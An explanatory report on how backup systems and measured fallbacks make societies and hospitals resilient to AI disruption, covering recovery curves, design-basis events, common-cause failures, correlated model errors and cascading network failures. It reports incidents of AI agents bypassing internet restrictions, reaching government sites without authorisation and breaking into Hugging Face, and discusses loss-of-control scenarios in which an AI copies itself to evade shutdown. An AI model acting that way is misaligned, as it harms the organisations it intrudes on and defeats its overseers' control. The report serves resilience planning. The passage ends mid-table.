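# Backup systems and societal resilience against advanced AI, and how to test them in simulation

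## What does it mean to make a society resilient to advanced AI?

Societal resilience to advanced AI is the ability of a society to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks involving AI systems whose abilities approach or exceed those of people. An AI system may break down, its supplier may withdraw it, someone may use it in an attack, or it may escape human control. Preparing for such shocks includes spare equipment, manual procedures, repair plans, insurance and law. Much of the engineering comes from power grids, aviation, finance and computing, where operators have decades of experience with failure. Researchers know far less about how well it applies to AI, and simulation is important because it lets them study this without the harm of a real disaster.

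### When a hospital's triage software stops

Triage is the sorting of emergency patients by urgency, and software now does part of it. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention* describes a system piloted in nine emergency departments in Shanghai. The system takes patients' vital signs from the hospital's records, analyses the complaint each patient reports and recommends one of four urgency levels to the nurse. It could stop working on a busy morning.

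A hospital may have a second copy of its triage system running on another server. This is redundancy, which means having more than one way to perform the same function. If the copy fails too, nurses can sort patients using their own judgement and a printed chart. This is a fallback, a way to continue a service, perhaps at a lower level, after its normal means has failed. Nurses working by hand will probably be slower, so the hospital has to set a minimum service level in advance. This is the least it must deliver during a disruption, stated as a number, such as twelve patients triaged an hour. If the department slows down, then takes only the most urgent cases as the strain increases, but stays open, engineers call this graceful degradation, meaning that performance falls in steps under stress instead of stopping altogether.

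Hospitals in southern New Zealand had a similar failure on 13 January 2026, although the applications that failed held records and did no triage. According to *Public Service Association says southern hospitals experienced major IT outage* (2026), from the public broadcaster RNZ, clinicians lost access to drug doses, test results and patient notes. They switched to paper, and their union reported delays for patients. Another outage followed a week later, and an alert told staff to use "offline downtime forms". The health service said care had continued safely throughout. An employee quoted in the Otago Daily Times' *Another IT outage hits southern hospitals* complained that nobody seemed to have followed up on how the outage affected patients or what the clinical risk had been. A minimum service level would have helped settle this disagreement, since anyone could have compared it with what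 the wards delivered.

### The recovery curve

Engineers often plot a disruption as a curve of service level against time. In a hypothetical example, an emergency department that normally triages 20 patients an hour loses its software at 08:00. It works at half its normal rate for the first hour, while staff find paper forms and call in colleagues, and then at three quarters of its normal rate until the software returns at 20:00.

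```
service level
100% |--------+                           +--------
     |        |...........................|
 75% |        |.....+---------------------+
     |        |.....|
 60% |- - - - |.....| - - - - - - - - - - - - - -  minimum service level
 50% |        +-----+
     |
  0% +--------+-----+---------------------+--------  time (not to scale)
            08:00 09:00                 20:00
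```

Write Q(t) for the service level at time t, as a fraction of normal, with t₀ for the moment of failure and t₁ for the return to normal. Then:

- depth = 1 − the lowest value of Q(t), which is 50% in the example;
- duration = t₁ − t₀, which is 12 hours;
- lost service = ∫ (1 − Q(t)) dt from t₀ to t₁, the dotted area.

The dotted area comes to (1 × 0.5) + (11 × 0.25) = 3.25 lost hours of full service, or 65 patients whom the department would normally have triaged in that time. Without any fallback, the hospital would have lost 12 hours of full service, or 240 patients. The outage lasts 12 hours either way, so a hospital that reports only its downtime leaves out most of what its fallback achieved.

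The area can also mislead. A total stop of one hour and a 5% slowdown lasting 20 hours both amount to losing one hour of full service, but the total stop is far more dangerous for someone having a heart attack. The chart should therefore also show the minimum service level. In the example, this is 60%, or twelve patients an hour, and the department is below it for the whole first hour.

Real outages rarely provide enough data to draw the whole curve. In New Zealand, a senior employee told RNZ that he received the first email about the fault at 7.35am and the message declaring it resolved at 8.16pm, 12 hours and 41 minutes later. But he and his colleagues still had trouble with at least one application the next day, so even the duration depends on who decides that the outage is over.

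A larger dataset covers 19 July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* reports disruptions at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals, based on scans of their internet addresses and the connection points through which their record systems exchange data. Of the services whose downtime it reports, 58.1% recovered within six hours and 7.8% stayed down for more than 48. The scans measured how long servers stopped answering, but couldn't detect whether nurses carried on with paper.

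Measuring the depth of a disruption requires data from inside the affected organization. Wretborn, Ekelund and Wilhelms (2019), in *Emergency Department Workload and Crowding During a Major Electronic Health Record Breakdown*, studied three Swedish emergency departments during 96 hours without their normal electronic records, 48 of them unplanned. Staff rated their workload from 1 to 6, and the researchers took occupancy, length of stay and admissions from the fallback system. Using several measures matters because a department may keep its patient numbers steady by exhausting its staff, which a curve of patients per hour would not show.

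### Changing the model or changing the world around it

The hospital can make all these preparations without changing the AI model. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) bases its argument on this distinction between modifying AI capabilities and adapting to them. Capability-modifying interventions, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests or filtering its outputs, affect which capabilities developers create and who gets access to them. Adaptation takes the capabilities and their spread as given, and reduces the resulting harm. The paper compares this with climate policy, which both cuts emissions and builds flood defences, and cites an OECD estimate that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation.

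Bernardi and colleagues argue for adaptation partly because the cost of training a model to a given level of capability falls over time. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took at least $4.6 million of computing, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. They cite an estimate that by 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. Controlling every developer above a fixed level of capability therefore becomes harder each year. The argument is weaker for the most capable systems at any given time, because fewer organisations can build them, and Bernardi and colleagues accept that controls on those systems may remain more feasible.

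They also argue that safeguards don't always prevent misuse, since some developers release models without them, users find ways around them, and thieves may steal a model. Safeguards can also hinder legitimate uses. Removing a model's knowledge of virology might hinder a bioterrorist, but it would also hinder students and vaccine researchers. None of this shows that adaptation would be enough by itself, and the authors present it as a complement to safeguards.

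In a plain-language essay, *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi cites road safety as a precedent. Road deaths began to fall around 1970 even as the number of vehicles grew. The example seems to support work on both sides of the distinction, because crumple zones and airbags changed the car while speed limits and drink-driving laws changed the conditions around it. The decline took decades, though, and Bernardi and colleagues admit that AI may present new problems faster than institutions can respond.

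The two kinds of intervention overlap more than their definitions suggest. The paper classes staged release, in which a company makes a model available gradually, as a way to control diffusion, but later recommends it because it gives society time to adapt. The paper also lists research on making AI systems act as people wish among its adaptive defences against loss of control, although most readers would class this research as work on the model.

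### Avoid, defend, remedy

Bernardi and colleagues describe harm from AI as a chain of five steps: a developer creates a capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it in a potentially harmful way, an initial harm occurs, and wider impact follows. Adaptation acts on the last three steps. Avoidance makes potentially harmful use rarer, defence makes that use less likely to cause an initial harm, and remedy limits the wider impact of any harm that occurs.

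In one example, a criminal uses a general-purpose model to automate spear phishing, sending fraudulent emails tailored to each recipient at an arms manufacturer. If the emails succeed, the criminal gains access to sensitive files, which is the initial harm. The impact comes later, when a foreign state buys the files and copies a weapon or learns its weaknesses.

To avoid the attack, the company could make its employees' names and contact details harder to find, and the government could make the threat of punishment more credible. To defend against it, the company could train staff to recognise such emails, install warning tools, and restrict the most sensitive files to a few people who need a colleague's approval to open them. As a remedy, it could plant false documents among the real ones. The government could also make working for the foreign buyer less attractive to engineers, since stolen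 documents are often hard to use without the people who understand them.

Acting at several points can be worthwhile because the reductions multiply. Expected damage is roughly the number of attacks, times the share that succeed, times the damage per success. Suppose there are 1,000 attacks a year, 2% succeed, and each success causes $1 million in damage. The expected damage is then $20 million a year. Halving each factor cuts this to $2.5 million, an eighth as much. This assumes that the measures don't interfere with one another, and a determined attacker may respond to better defences by sending more emails.

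The right remedy depends on which impact the planner has in mind. Bernardi's essay treats phishing as a financial scam and suggests insurance or compensation for the victims as the remedy. Compensation may make up for stolen money, but it can't keep hospital equipment running during a power cut. For AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure, Bernardi and colleagues also list backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the electricity grid as remedies. They offer these measures only to show how the framework can generate ideas, and make no claim about their merits.

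They define resilience as the capacity to keep adapting by repeatedly identifying and assessing risks, finding and assessing possible responses, then implementing those responses and measuring how well they work. This cycle depends on society surviving each round in good enough shape to start the next. They acknowledge this problem and warn that some pathways to harm could do permanent damage if they run unchecked even temporarily.

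### Resist, absorb, recover, adapt

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, defines resilience more broadly, as "the ability of societal systems to resist, absorb, recover from, and adapt to" the shocks and harms associated with general-purpose AI. It treats resilience as one layer of protection alongside developers' risk management and technical safeguards. The four verbs correspond fairly well to parts of the recovery curve, as the report's examples for AI-enabled cyberattacks illustrate.

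| Function | Example from Bengio and colleagues | Effect on the recovery curve |
|---|---|---|
| Resist | Multi-factor login; regular searches for weaknesses | Makes a drop less likely or smaller |
| Absorb | Isolating infected systems while backup infrastructure keeps critical operations going | Limits the depth |
| Recover | Rebuilding systems from offline backups | Shortens the duration |
| Adapt | Incentives for better security; incident reporting | Improves the curve of the next attack |

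The two frameworks classify the same measures differently. The hospital's paper forms count as absorption in Bengio and colleagues' framework, because staff use them during the shock, but as remedy in Bernardi and colleagues' framework, because the initial harm has already happened.

Bengio and colleagues describe AI resilience efforts as "uneven and largely untested". They regard procedures for responding to cyber incidents as relatively mature and tools for detecting AI-generated content as nascent. For most measures they found little concrete evidence of effectiveness in an AI context, and the examples in their table come from precedents that didn't involve AI. The measures may still work. Restoring computers from offline backups, for example, is ordinary practice, and it probably works whether a person or an AI agent wrote the malicious code. It is unclear what happens when an attack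 is faster or broader than any in the precedents, or when the restored service itself needs the AI system that went down.

A service's recovery also depends on the recovery of other services. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights continued to run late because road and rail delays kept airline employees from getting to work. Similarly, a hospital with excellent paper procedures may still struggle to operate if its nurses can't reach the building.

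### Where the idea came from, and what businesses mean by it

The word "resilience" reached AI policy by several routes. In 1973 the ecologist C. S. Holling used it for the capacity of an ecosystem to absorb disturbance and persist, possibly in a changed form. Safety engineers later applied it to organisations that keep working under conditions their designers didn't foresee, and disaster planners applied it to communities hit by floods and earthquakes. These meanings differ. The recovery curve uses the old level of service as the target, while an ecologist would also call a system resilient if it survived by becoming something different.

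The social-science concept of resilience entered AI research through efforts to measure it. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi et al., 2025) takes societal resilience to mean the ability of groups or communities to cope with external stresses, notes that this definition is contested, and looks for measurable indicators of the capacities behind it. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) extends the framework to individual companies and keeps its definitions of those capacities. Coping capacity covers the resources that help a society absorb, respond to and recover from a shock in its immediate aftermath, such as a supply of paper forms. Transformative capacity covers interventions that make lasting changes to societal systems. A training system that keeps every nurse able to triage unaided is closer to this second kind.

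Businesses use "AI resilience" more loosely. *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026) reports that British searches for the term rose by 4,500% in a year, and that the more than 50 experts who offered their views did not entirely agree on its meaning. Backup teams use it to mean restoring a system after an AI agent has wrongly deleted something. Security teams use it to mean treating each agent as a new kind of identity, and governance teams use it to mean having proof for regulators. A company can be resilient in all these senses and still be unable to serve its customers when its AI supplier goes offline.

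### Kinds of simulated test

Simulation offers a way to try out backup measures before a real shock does. The main kinds are:

- Fault injection: engineers deliberately cause failures in a system to see whether it copes.
- Cyber range: attackers and defenders practise on an isolated copy of a computer network.
- Digital twin: operators try out failures and repairs on a computer model of a particular physical system, which measured data keep in step with the original.
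- Tabletop exercise: participants play decision-makers facing a scripted crisis and talk through their choices.
- Agent-based model: many simulated actors follow rules, or language models play them, and researchers observe the collective result.

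## What disruptions should backup systems be designed for?

Each of these tests, like the design of the backup itself, starts from a shock that someone has chosen. Engineers call the set of events that a system must survive its "design basis". Each entry names an event and gives its size and duration. For example, a dam must pass a flood of a given number of cubic metres per second, or a hospital generator must carry the full load for a given number of hours. Any event outside the set is "beyond design basis", and the designers don't guarantee that the system will survive it.

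The choice of which disruptions to plan for can matter more than the quality of the backup equipment. The operator of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan had assessed the site for a tsunami of about 6 metres. The plant's backup diesel generators started and ran normally after the earthquake in March 2011, but the tsunami that followed was more than twice that height and flooded nearly all of them at once.

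For natural hazards, engineers usually choose how rare an event to design for. If a flood above a certain level has probability p in any year, the chance of at least one in n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. There is therefore a 26% chance that a flood will exceed the level of a wall built for the one-in-100-year flood within 30 years. This method needs a long record, but the record for AI covers only a few years, and the systems have changed every few months during that time.

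Nuclear security offers a model for planning against AI disruption. American regulators can't rely on a record of past assaults on reactors, so they describe a hypothetical attacker, including its weapons and help from insiders, and require plants to defend against it. They call this attacker the design-basis threat. A design basis for AI disruption would probably also have to rest on described scenarios, and there is no settled one yet.

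A 2024 workshop report from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, divides the risk to critical infrastructure in two: failures of the AI that operators install, and malicious use of AI against them. Events since then suggest a longer list of disruptions:

- An AI service that others depend on becomes unavailable, even if nothing is wrong with it.
- People or AI agents attack essential systems.
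- Authorities shut down computing or networks to contain an AI.
- Human skills and institutions decay until nobody can take over.

### An AI service becomes unavailable

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable model for general use, and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected security partners. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that it was switching both off for all customers. It did not block only foreign nationals because the order took effect immediately and, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

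The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days later. Access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, so McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, counts 19 days. Customers who used Fable 5 through the Amazon, Google or Microsoft clouds waited longer. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access to Mythos 5 the week before. The government decided who regained access first, so a foreign hospital could not have paid to get it back sooner.

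An ordinary outage is much shorter than the suspension. *Elevated errors across Fable 5* (2026), from the incident tracker Pingoru, lists one on 17 July that lasted 1 hour and 11 minutes. Many businesses can wait that long. The suspension lasted more than 350 times as long, and on the first day nobody could tell customers when it would end.

This was a mild test of dependence, though. Customers had used Fable 5 for only three days, Anthropic's other models kept working, and most businesses could presumably return to whatever they had used the week before. It would be far worse for a hospital to lose a model it had built into its work over two years, or for an order to cover all of a company's models. When Fable 5 came back, Anthropic had added a filter that flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and passed blocked requests to an older model. Customers who used Fable 5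 mainly for debugging may therefore have recovered slightly less than the full service they had before.

OpenAI's pause in September 2026 seems to have been narrower than its wording suggests. On 20 September, a model in training got around its internet restrictions. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to its report, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Inference means running a trained model, and tool use means letting it act through other software. If that description is literal, the pause would have stopped every customer's agent that ran on those models.

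Indirect evidence suggests that OpenAI's 11-day pause was internal and that customers kept their service. *OpenAI Hits Pause* (2026), from the small technology site Digital Matters, found OpenAI's top model, GPT-6 Astra, still available on 29 September, and OpenAI released the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol the same day. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying it had resumed "internal inference" when the pause ended on 1 October. An earlier pause, which OpenAI described in August, also applied to inference in its research clusters. OpenAI did cancel the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which customers were expecting, but it did so because the model sometimes acted without permission in tests.

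A future pause could affect the deployment of AI systems. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company may slow or stop the deployment of systems it cannot safeguard.

High demand can also make a service unavailable, at least to new customers. *OpenAI pauses $200 ChatGPT Pro sign-ups as Astra demand strains its systems* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped taking new subscribers to its most expensive personal plan in September 2026. A hospital that waits for an emergency before signing up with a second provider may be turned away because too many others are trying to sign up at the same time.

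A withdrawal can therefore take effect within hours and without warning, reach every customer in the world and last for weeks. The AI's work stops, but power, networks, data and staff remain available. For the emergency department in the earlier example, a design-basis entry might read, "All models from the main supplier stop at 5pm on a Friday, without notice, for 30 days, and the department must still triage twelve patients an hour."

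### Attacks on essential systems

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points. The attackers got into only a small number of their targets, and the model sometimes claimed to have found login details that didn't work. Anthropic's figures suggest that a small team can now attack many organisations at once, so a recovery plan that relies on borrowing experts from a neighbour might fail because the neighbour is under attack too.

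The campaign stole information and, as far as is known, stopped no services. Backups cannot make stolen files secret again, but they would help if an intruder with the same access tried to delete records or shut down equipment.

An attack may also happen without anyone intending it. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI later apologised and said its models had accessed four Australian government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation. The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Australia first heard about this in September, from an email sent to a public mailbox.

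If an intruder alters a hospital's records and nobody notices for three months, every copy made in those months may contain the alterations. The hospital then needs an older clean copy and a way to rebuild three months of entries. A design basis for attack should therefore specify how long the intruder may have gone unnoticed.

An AI developer may see warning signs of an attack by AI agents, but the target gets no time to prepare if the developer doesn't share them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff had seen agents reaching the internet without permission weeks before agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

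By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. The known damage is small, however. The incidents Condon describes at American agencies did not appear to expose non-public information, and the Department of Education found no effect on its website or databases.

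Leo Simonovich, who heads industrial cybersecurity at Siemens Energy, argues in POWER magazine that AI can find and exploit a weakness within 15 minutes, while infrastructure companies take months to discover and recover from an attack. His employer sells security services, and he cites no data for either figure. Even so, better AI may speed up an attack, but repairing physical equipment still takes spare parts and engineers on site.

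### Shutdowns to contain an AI

No government is publicly known to have closed a data centre or cut a network to contain an AI. The nearest examples are small shutdowns inside companies. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that on 20 July 2026 OpenAI shut down the service that ran its isolated training environments, after agents had compromised it. In the September incident, the training run failed to stop automatically. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer had acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard. Stopping even one run in one company can take hours, and a capable AI might use that time to spread, so planners shouldn't assume that a shutdown will stay small.

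The Fable 5 order shows that a restriction on just two models can affect many more people than it names. Closing a data centre would affect even more, since its machines may also run payroll, hospital records and a rival company's AI. The effects could extend across a region or a whole country. They would include the loss of communications, including many of the tools that engineers use to repair other systems.

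Hospitals should probably plan to get no warning of the shutdown. Authorities would know about it beforehand and could, in principle, tell hospitals to prepare, but a public warning might also reach the AI, which could use the time to copy itself elsewhere.

A shutdown meant to contain an AI may also call for slower recovery, although faster is normally better. Many computing systems automatically move their work to another site when one fails, which could keep the AI running too. The authorities may therefore want services to stay down until somebody has checked them.

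How large a shutdown belongs in the design basis depends on how badly control has failed. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed scenarios in the literature and graded them by severity, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. They arrived at three degrees:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain.
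- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult to contain, but possible, perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, such as human extinction.

A planner could match a deviation to isolating a few machines, and a bounded loss of control to a regional shutdown lasting days. Strict loss of control has to stay outside the design basis, because a plan to restore services assumes that people are left to restore them. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries are rough, and they give no probabilities. They also exclude human disempowerment, the loss of people's ability to direct their own affairs, as too uncertain for their method, though a milder form of it is easier to plan for.

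### Nobody left who can take over

Skills can decay while every service is running normally. If software triages a hospital's patients for five years, newly trained nurses may never have done triage alone, and the experienced ones retire. Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that after clinics in Poland introduced AI for colonoscopies, their doctors found fewer precancerous growths when working without it, which suggests that some decline can begin within months.

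The effect shows up only when something else fails. In the earlier 12-hour outage, nurses working by hand kept the backlog to 65 patients. Suppose that years of reliance on software have cut their manual rate to 40% of normal, or eight patients an hour. The same outage would leave the department 144 patients behind, and it would spend all 12 hours below its minimum service level. A test that only switched on the spare server would miss the problem, because no machine has changed.

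Institutions can decay too. A hospital may stop printing paper forms, or lose the position with the authority to order a switch to paper. CSET found that responsibility for AI risk was often unclear within companies, and one workshop participant called it a "hot potato" that executives pass around. CSET also notes that many infrastructure providers lack the expertise to manage AI systems. A provider that has never had this expertise depends on its supplier from the start.

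This kind of disruption can be detected years in advance, but few organisations will notice it unless they measure how well people work without the software. It can affect a whole profession, since hospitals buy similar tools and schools train people for the same jobs. As people lose the ability to work without the software, they also lose the fallback for the other three disruptions.

### Matching backups to disruptions

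The table applies five common backups to the emergency department.

| Backup | AI service withdrawn | Attack on the hospital | Shutdown to contain an AI | Skills lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second AI provider | Helps, if it has capacity and the same order doesn't cover it | Little help if the hospital's own network is down | No help if the shutdown stops both providers or the connection to them | No help; may hide the loss |
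| AI model on the hospital's own computers | Helps | Helps only if the attacker hasn't reached those computers | Helps only if the authorities let it run | No help; may hide the loss |
| Offline copies of records | Little help, since the records are intact | Helps, if a copy predates the intrusion | Helps, if staff can read them without the network | No help by itself |
| Backup generator | No help | Helps if the attack cuts the power | Helps if the authorities cut the power | No help |
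| Staff who regularly practise by hand | Helps, at a slower rate | Keeps patients moving but can't restore records | Helps, while supplies and transport last | Prevents much of the loss |

Practised staff come closest to a backup for every disruption, at least in triage, where people did the whole job before the software existed. But a bank that screens millions of card payments a day for fraud, for example, could not replace its software with clerks, however well trained, and would have to accept more fraud or refuse more payments.

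The disruptions can also cause one another. In July 2026 the break-in at Hugging Face led OpenAI to pause some of its own models. On a larger scale, an attack on a power grid might lead authorities to cut networks and a supplier to suspend its models, and nurses might then find that they have become slow at working by hand. A hospital that tests each failure separately could pass every test and still be unprepared for several failures at once. Its design basis needs at least one combination of disruptions, such as three days without AI or internet, with nurses working by hand at a recently measured rate.

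## When does a second system help, and when does it fail with the first?

A backup is useful only if it works when the main system doesn't. That depends partly on how reliable each system is, but often more on what the two have in common. Engineers have studied this for decades in pumps, generators and aircraft parts. The evidence on AI models is recent, and much of it concerns wrong answers rather than outages.

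### The arithmetic of a second copy

Suppose a hospital's triage software is down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year, and the hospital installs a second copy that is down just as often. If the copies fail independently, one being down doesn't change the chance that the other is down. If each copy is down with probability q, both are then down at once with probability q², which here is 0.01%, or about 53 minutes a year.

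Real copies usually share something, such as a power supply, a programming mistake or an administrator who can switch off both. The beta-factor model, a standard tool in nuclear safety, allows for this with one extra number. A share β of each copy's failures comes from causes that strike every copy at once, and the remaining failures are independent. Then:

P(both down) ≈ (1 − β)²q² + βq

The first term covers separate faults that happen to coincide, and the second covers common-cause failures. With q = 1% and β = 10%, the terms are 0.0081% and 0.1%, so both copies are down about 0.11% of the time. The table lists this in hours a year.

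| Copies | Independent | β = 10% | β = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 hours | 88 hours | 88 hours |
| 2 | 53 minutes | 9.5 hours | 5.2 hours |
| 3 | 32 seconds | 8.8 hours | 4.4 hours |

The second copy is still worth adding, since it removes almost 90% of the downtime. The third saves only about 40 minutes a year, and more copies can never bring the total below βq, or 8.8 hours. Halving β saves more than four hours without adding a copy.

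A β of 10% is plausible for equipment. In the NASA conference paper *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, Jones (2025) attributes about a tenth of all failures to common causes and concludes that adding identical units beyond the first two or three usually helps little. For nuclear plants, Idaho National Laboratory's *CCF Parameter Estimates* derives more detailed versions of β from 15 years of failure reports. AI services have no record that long, so a β for two AI providers would be largely a guess.

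The formula also leaves out the switch from one copy to the other. Marc's Blog (2019), by a software engineer, gives the example of a standby database that takes over with empty caches, which are temporary stores of frequently used data. The standby may then be much slower just as all the traffic reaches it. If it can't handle the load, it fails minutes after the first database, whatever the value of β.

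### One file, 8.5 million computers

The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 shows how hard a common cause of failure can be to spot. CrowdStrike's security program runs deep inside the operating system, and the company regularly sends it small files describing new kinds of attack. The faulty file required 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. The program tried to read the missing input from memory it was not allowed to access, and Windows crashed.

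CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had crashed by then. Technicians had to delete the file by hand on many of them.

A hospital with two servers in separate buildings, on separate power supplies, could still have lost both because they ran the same security program. A neighbouring hospital that might otherwise have taken its patients could have lost its servers for the same reason. Macs and Linux machines kept working because the file went only to Windows machines. Shared repair work also mattered, since a technician who takes twenty minutes to restore one server needs more than a working week to restore 200.

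### Programs written apart that fail together

A simple response is to make the second system different from the first. In N-version programming, an idea from the 1970s, several teams write the same program without talking to one another. All the versions run at once, and the system takes the majority's answer. This could make the system much more reliable if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether they do.

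Researchers gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification for part of a missile defence system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each student's program had to pass 200 test cases. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). This actually happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed together.

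The shared faults appeared at both universities, so local teaching doesn't explain them. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which goes wrong in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different orders. Some parts of a problem are hard for everybody, and this is enough to stop failures from being independent. Suppose that 2% of inputs are hard, and that each program fails on its own random half of those and on none of the others. Each program then fails 1% of the time. But two programs written in isolation both fail on 2% × ½ × ½ = 0.5% of inputs, which is 50 times the q² = 0.01% expected if their failures were independent.

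The programs were short, at most about 1,000 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson claim only that the method may deliver less reliability than one would calculate by assuming independent failures, not that it is useless.

Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with coding agents, AI systems that write and test software by themselves. The study used five agent products and 23 underlying models, and requested each program in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 test cases. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with the 115 expected. Changing the language helped little. Of the 146 pairs in different languages where both programs had failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. The most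 common mistake was again geometric, with many programs drawing the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them.

Ron and colleagues nevertheless found that voting helped. The average program failed 387 times, while the average group of three, deciding by majority, failed 131 times. The average for single programs is a little misleading, because one bad program accounts for more than half of all the failures. Without it, the average would be about 173. Voting removed the mistakes that only this program made, because the other two members of its group outvoted it, but it didn't remove mistakes that two members shared, which are the software equivalent of the βq term. The groups that failed at least once failed about 416 times on average.

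### Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

A hospital might ask a second AI model to check the first one's triage recommendations. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how independent such a check would be. They used existing answers to multiple-choice questions from 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. For each pair of models, they looked only at the questions both got wrong.

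On the smaller leaderboard, Stanford's Helm, each question has three wrong options, so two models that both answered wrongly would pick the same option a third of the time by chance. In fact, they did so 60% of the time. On the larger leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

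This last result is a problem for anyone planning a backup, because the best replacement for a good model would normally be another good model. Part of the result may come from errors in the answer key, since two good models that both give the right answer will then both be marked wrong and appear to share a mistake. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, although Ron and colleagues' experiment suggests that newer ones still share mistakes.

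Buying from a different company doesn't guarantee a different model. A Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the Helm questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

Shared errors can also affect a whole society. In one simulation, up to 20 firms each picked a model at random to rank applicants for the same job, and interviewed their top quarter. Even with 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If each firm had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% (0.75²⁰) would have got none. Some of the excluded applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so shared errors don't explain the whole gap. But when models share errors, an applicant whom one model misjudges is less likely to find a firm whose model judges better.

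None of these figures is a β for outages. Models that make the same mistakes might not go offline together, and very different models might lose power at the same time because they run in the same data centre. A hospital needs models that make different mistakes for a second opinion and models that run on different infrastructure for continuous service, and it has to check for each separately.

### When each system needs the other

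Two systems can also cause each other to fail even if they share no parts. For example, power stations need servers to control them, and the servers need electricity. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2010) models such pairs of networks mathematically. In the model, each station is paired with one server, and if either fails, so does the other. A station or server also fails if it is cut off from the largest connected group in its own network.

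A small invented example has six stations and six servers. Station 1 and server 1 depend on each other, as do station 2 and server 2, and so on.

```
power stations     3 --- 2 --- 4 --- 5 --- 6
                               |
                               1

control servers    2 --- 1 --- 3 --- 5 --- 6
                               |
                               4
```

Suppose that station 1 fails. If the power network stood alone, the other five stations would carry on. With the servers attached, the failure spreads:

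1. Server 1 loses power. Server 2 reached the others only through server 1, so it stops too.
2. Station 2 loses its server. Station 3 reached the others only through station 2, so it stops too.
3. Server 3 loses power, and server 4 loses its only link.
4. Station 4 loses its server. Stations 5 and 6 still have each other and their servers, and the cascade ends.

One fault has stopped four of the six stations. A battery for server 1 would have prevented all of it except the original failure.

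For large random networks, the outcome depends on a, the average number of links per node, and p, the fraction of nodes that survive the first shock. When a fraction x of a network's nodes remains, the largest connected group contains a share S of them, where S = 1 − e^(−axS). The calculation starts with x = p. At each stage, the working fraction of the whole network is x × S, and the next stage starts with x = p × S. With an average of four links per node and half the nodes lost at the start, the calculation gives the following values.

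| Stage | x | S | Still working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 40% |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 25% |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 13% |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0 | 0% |

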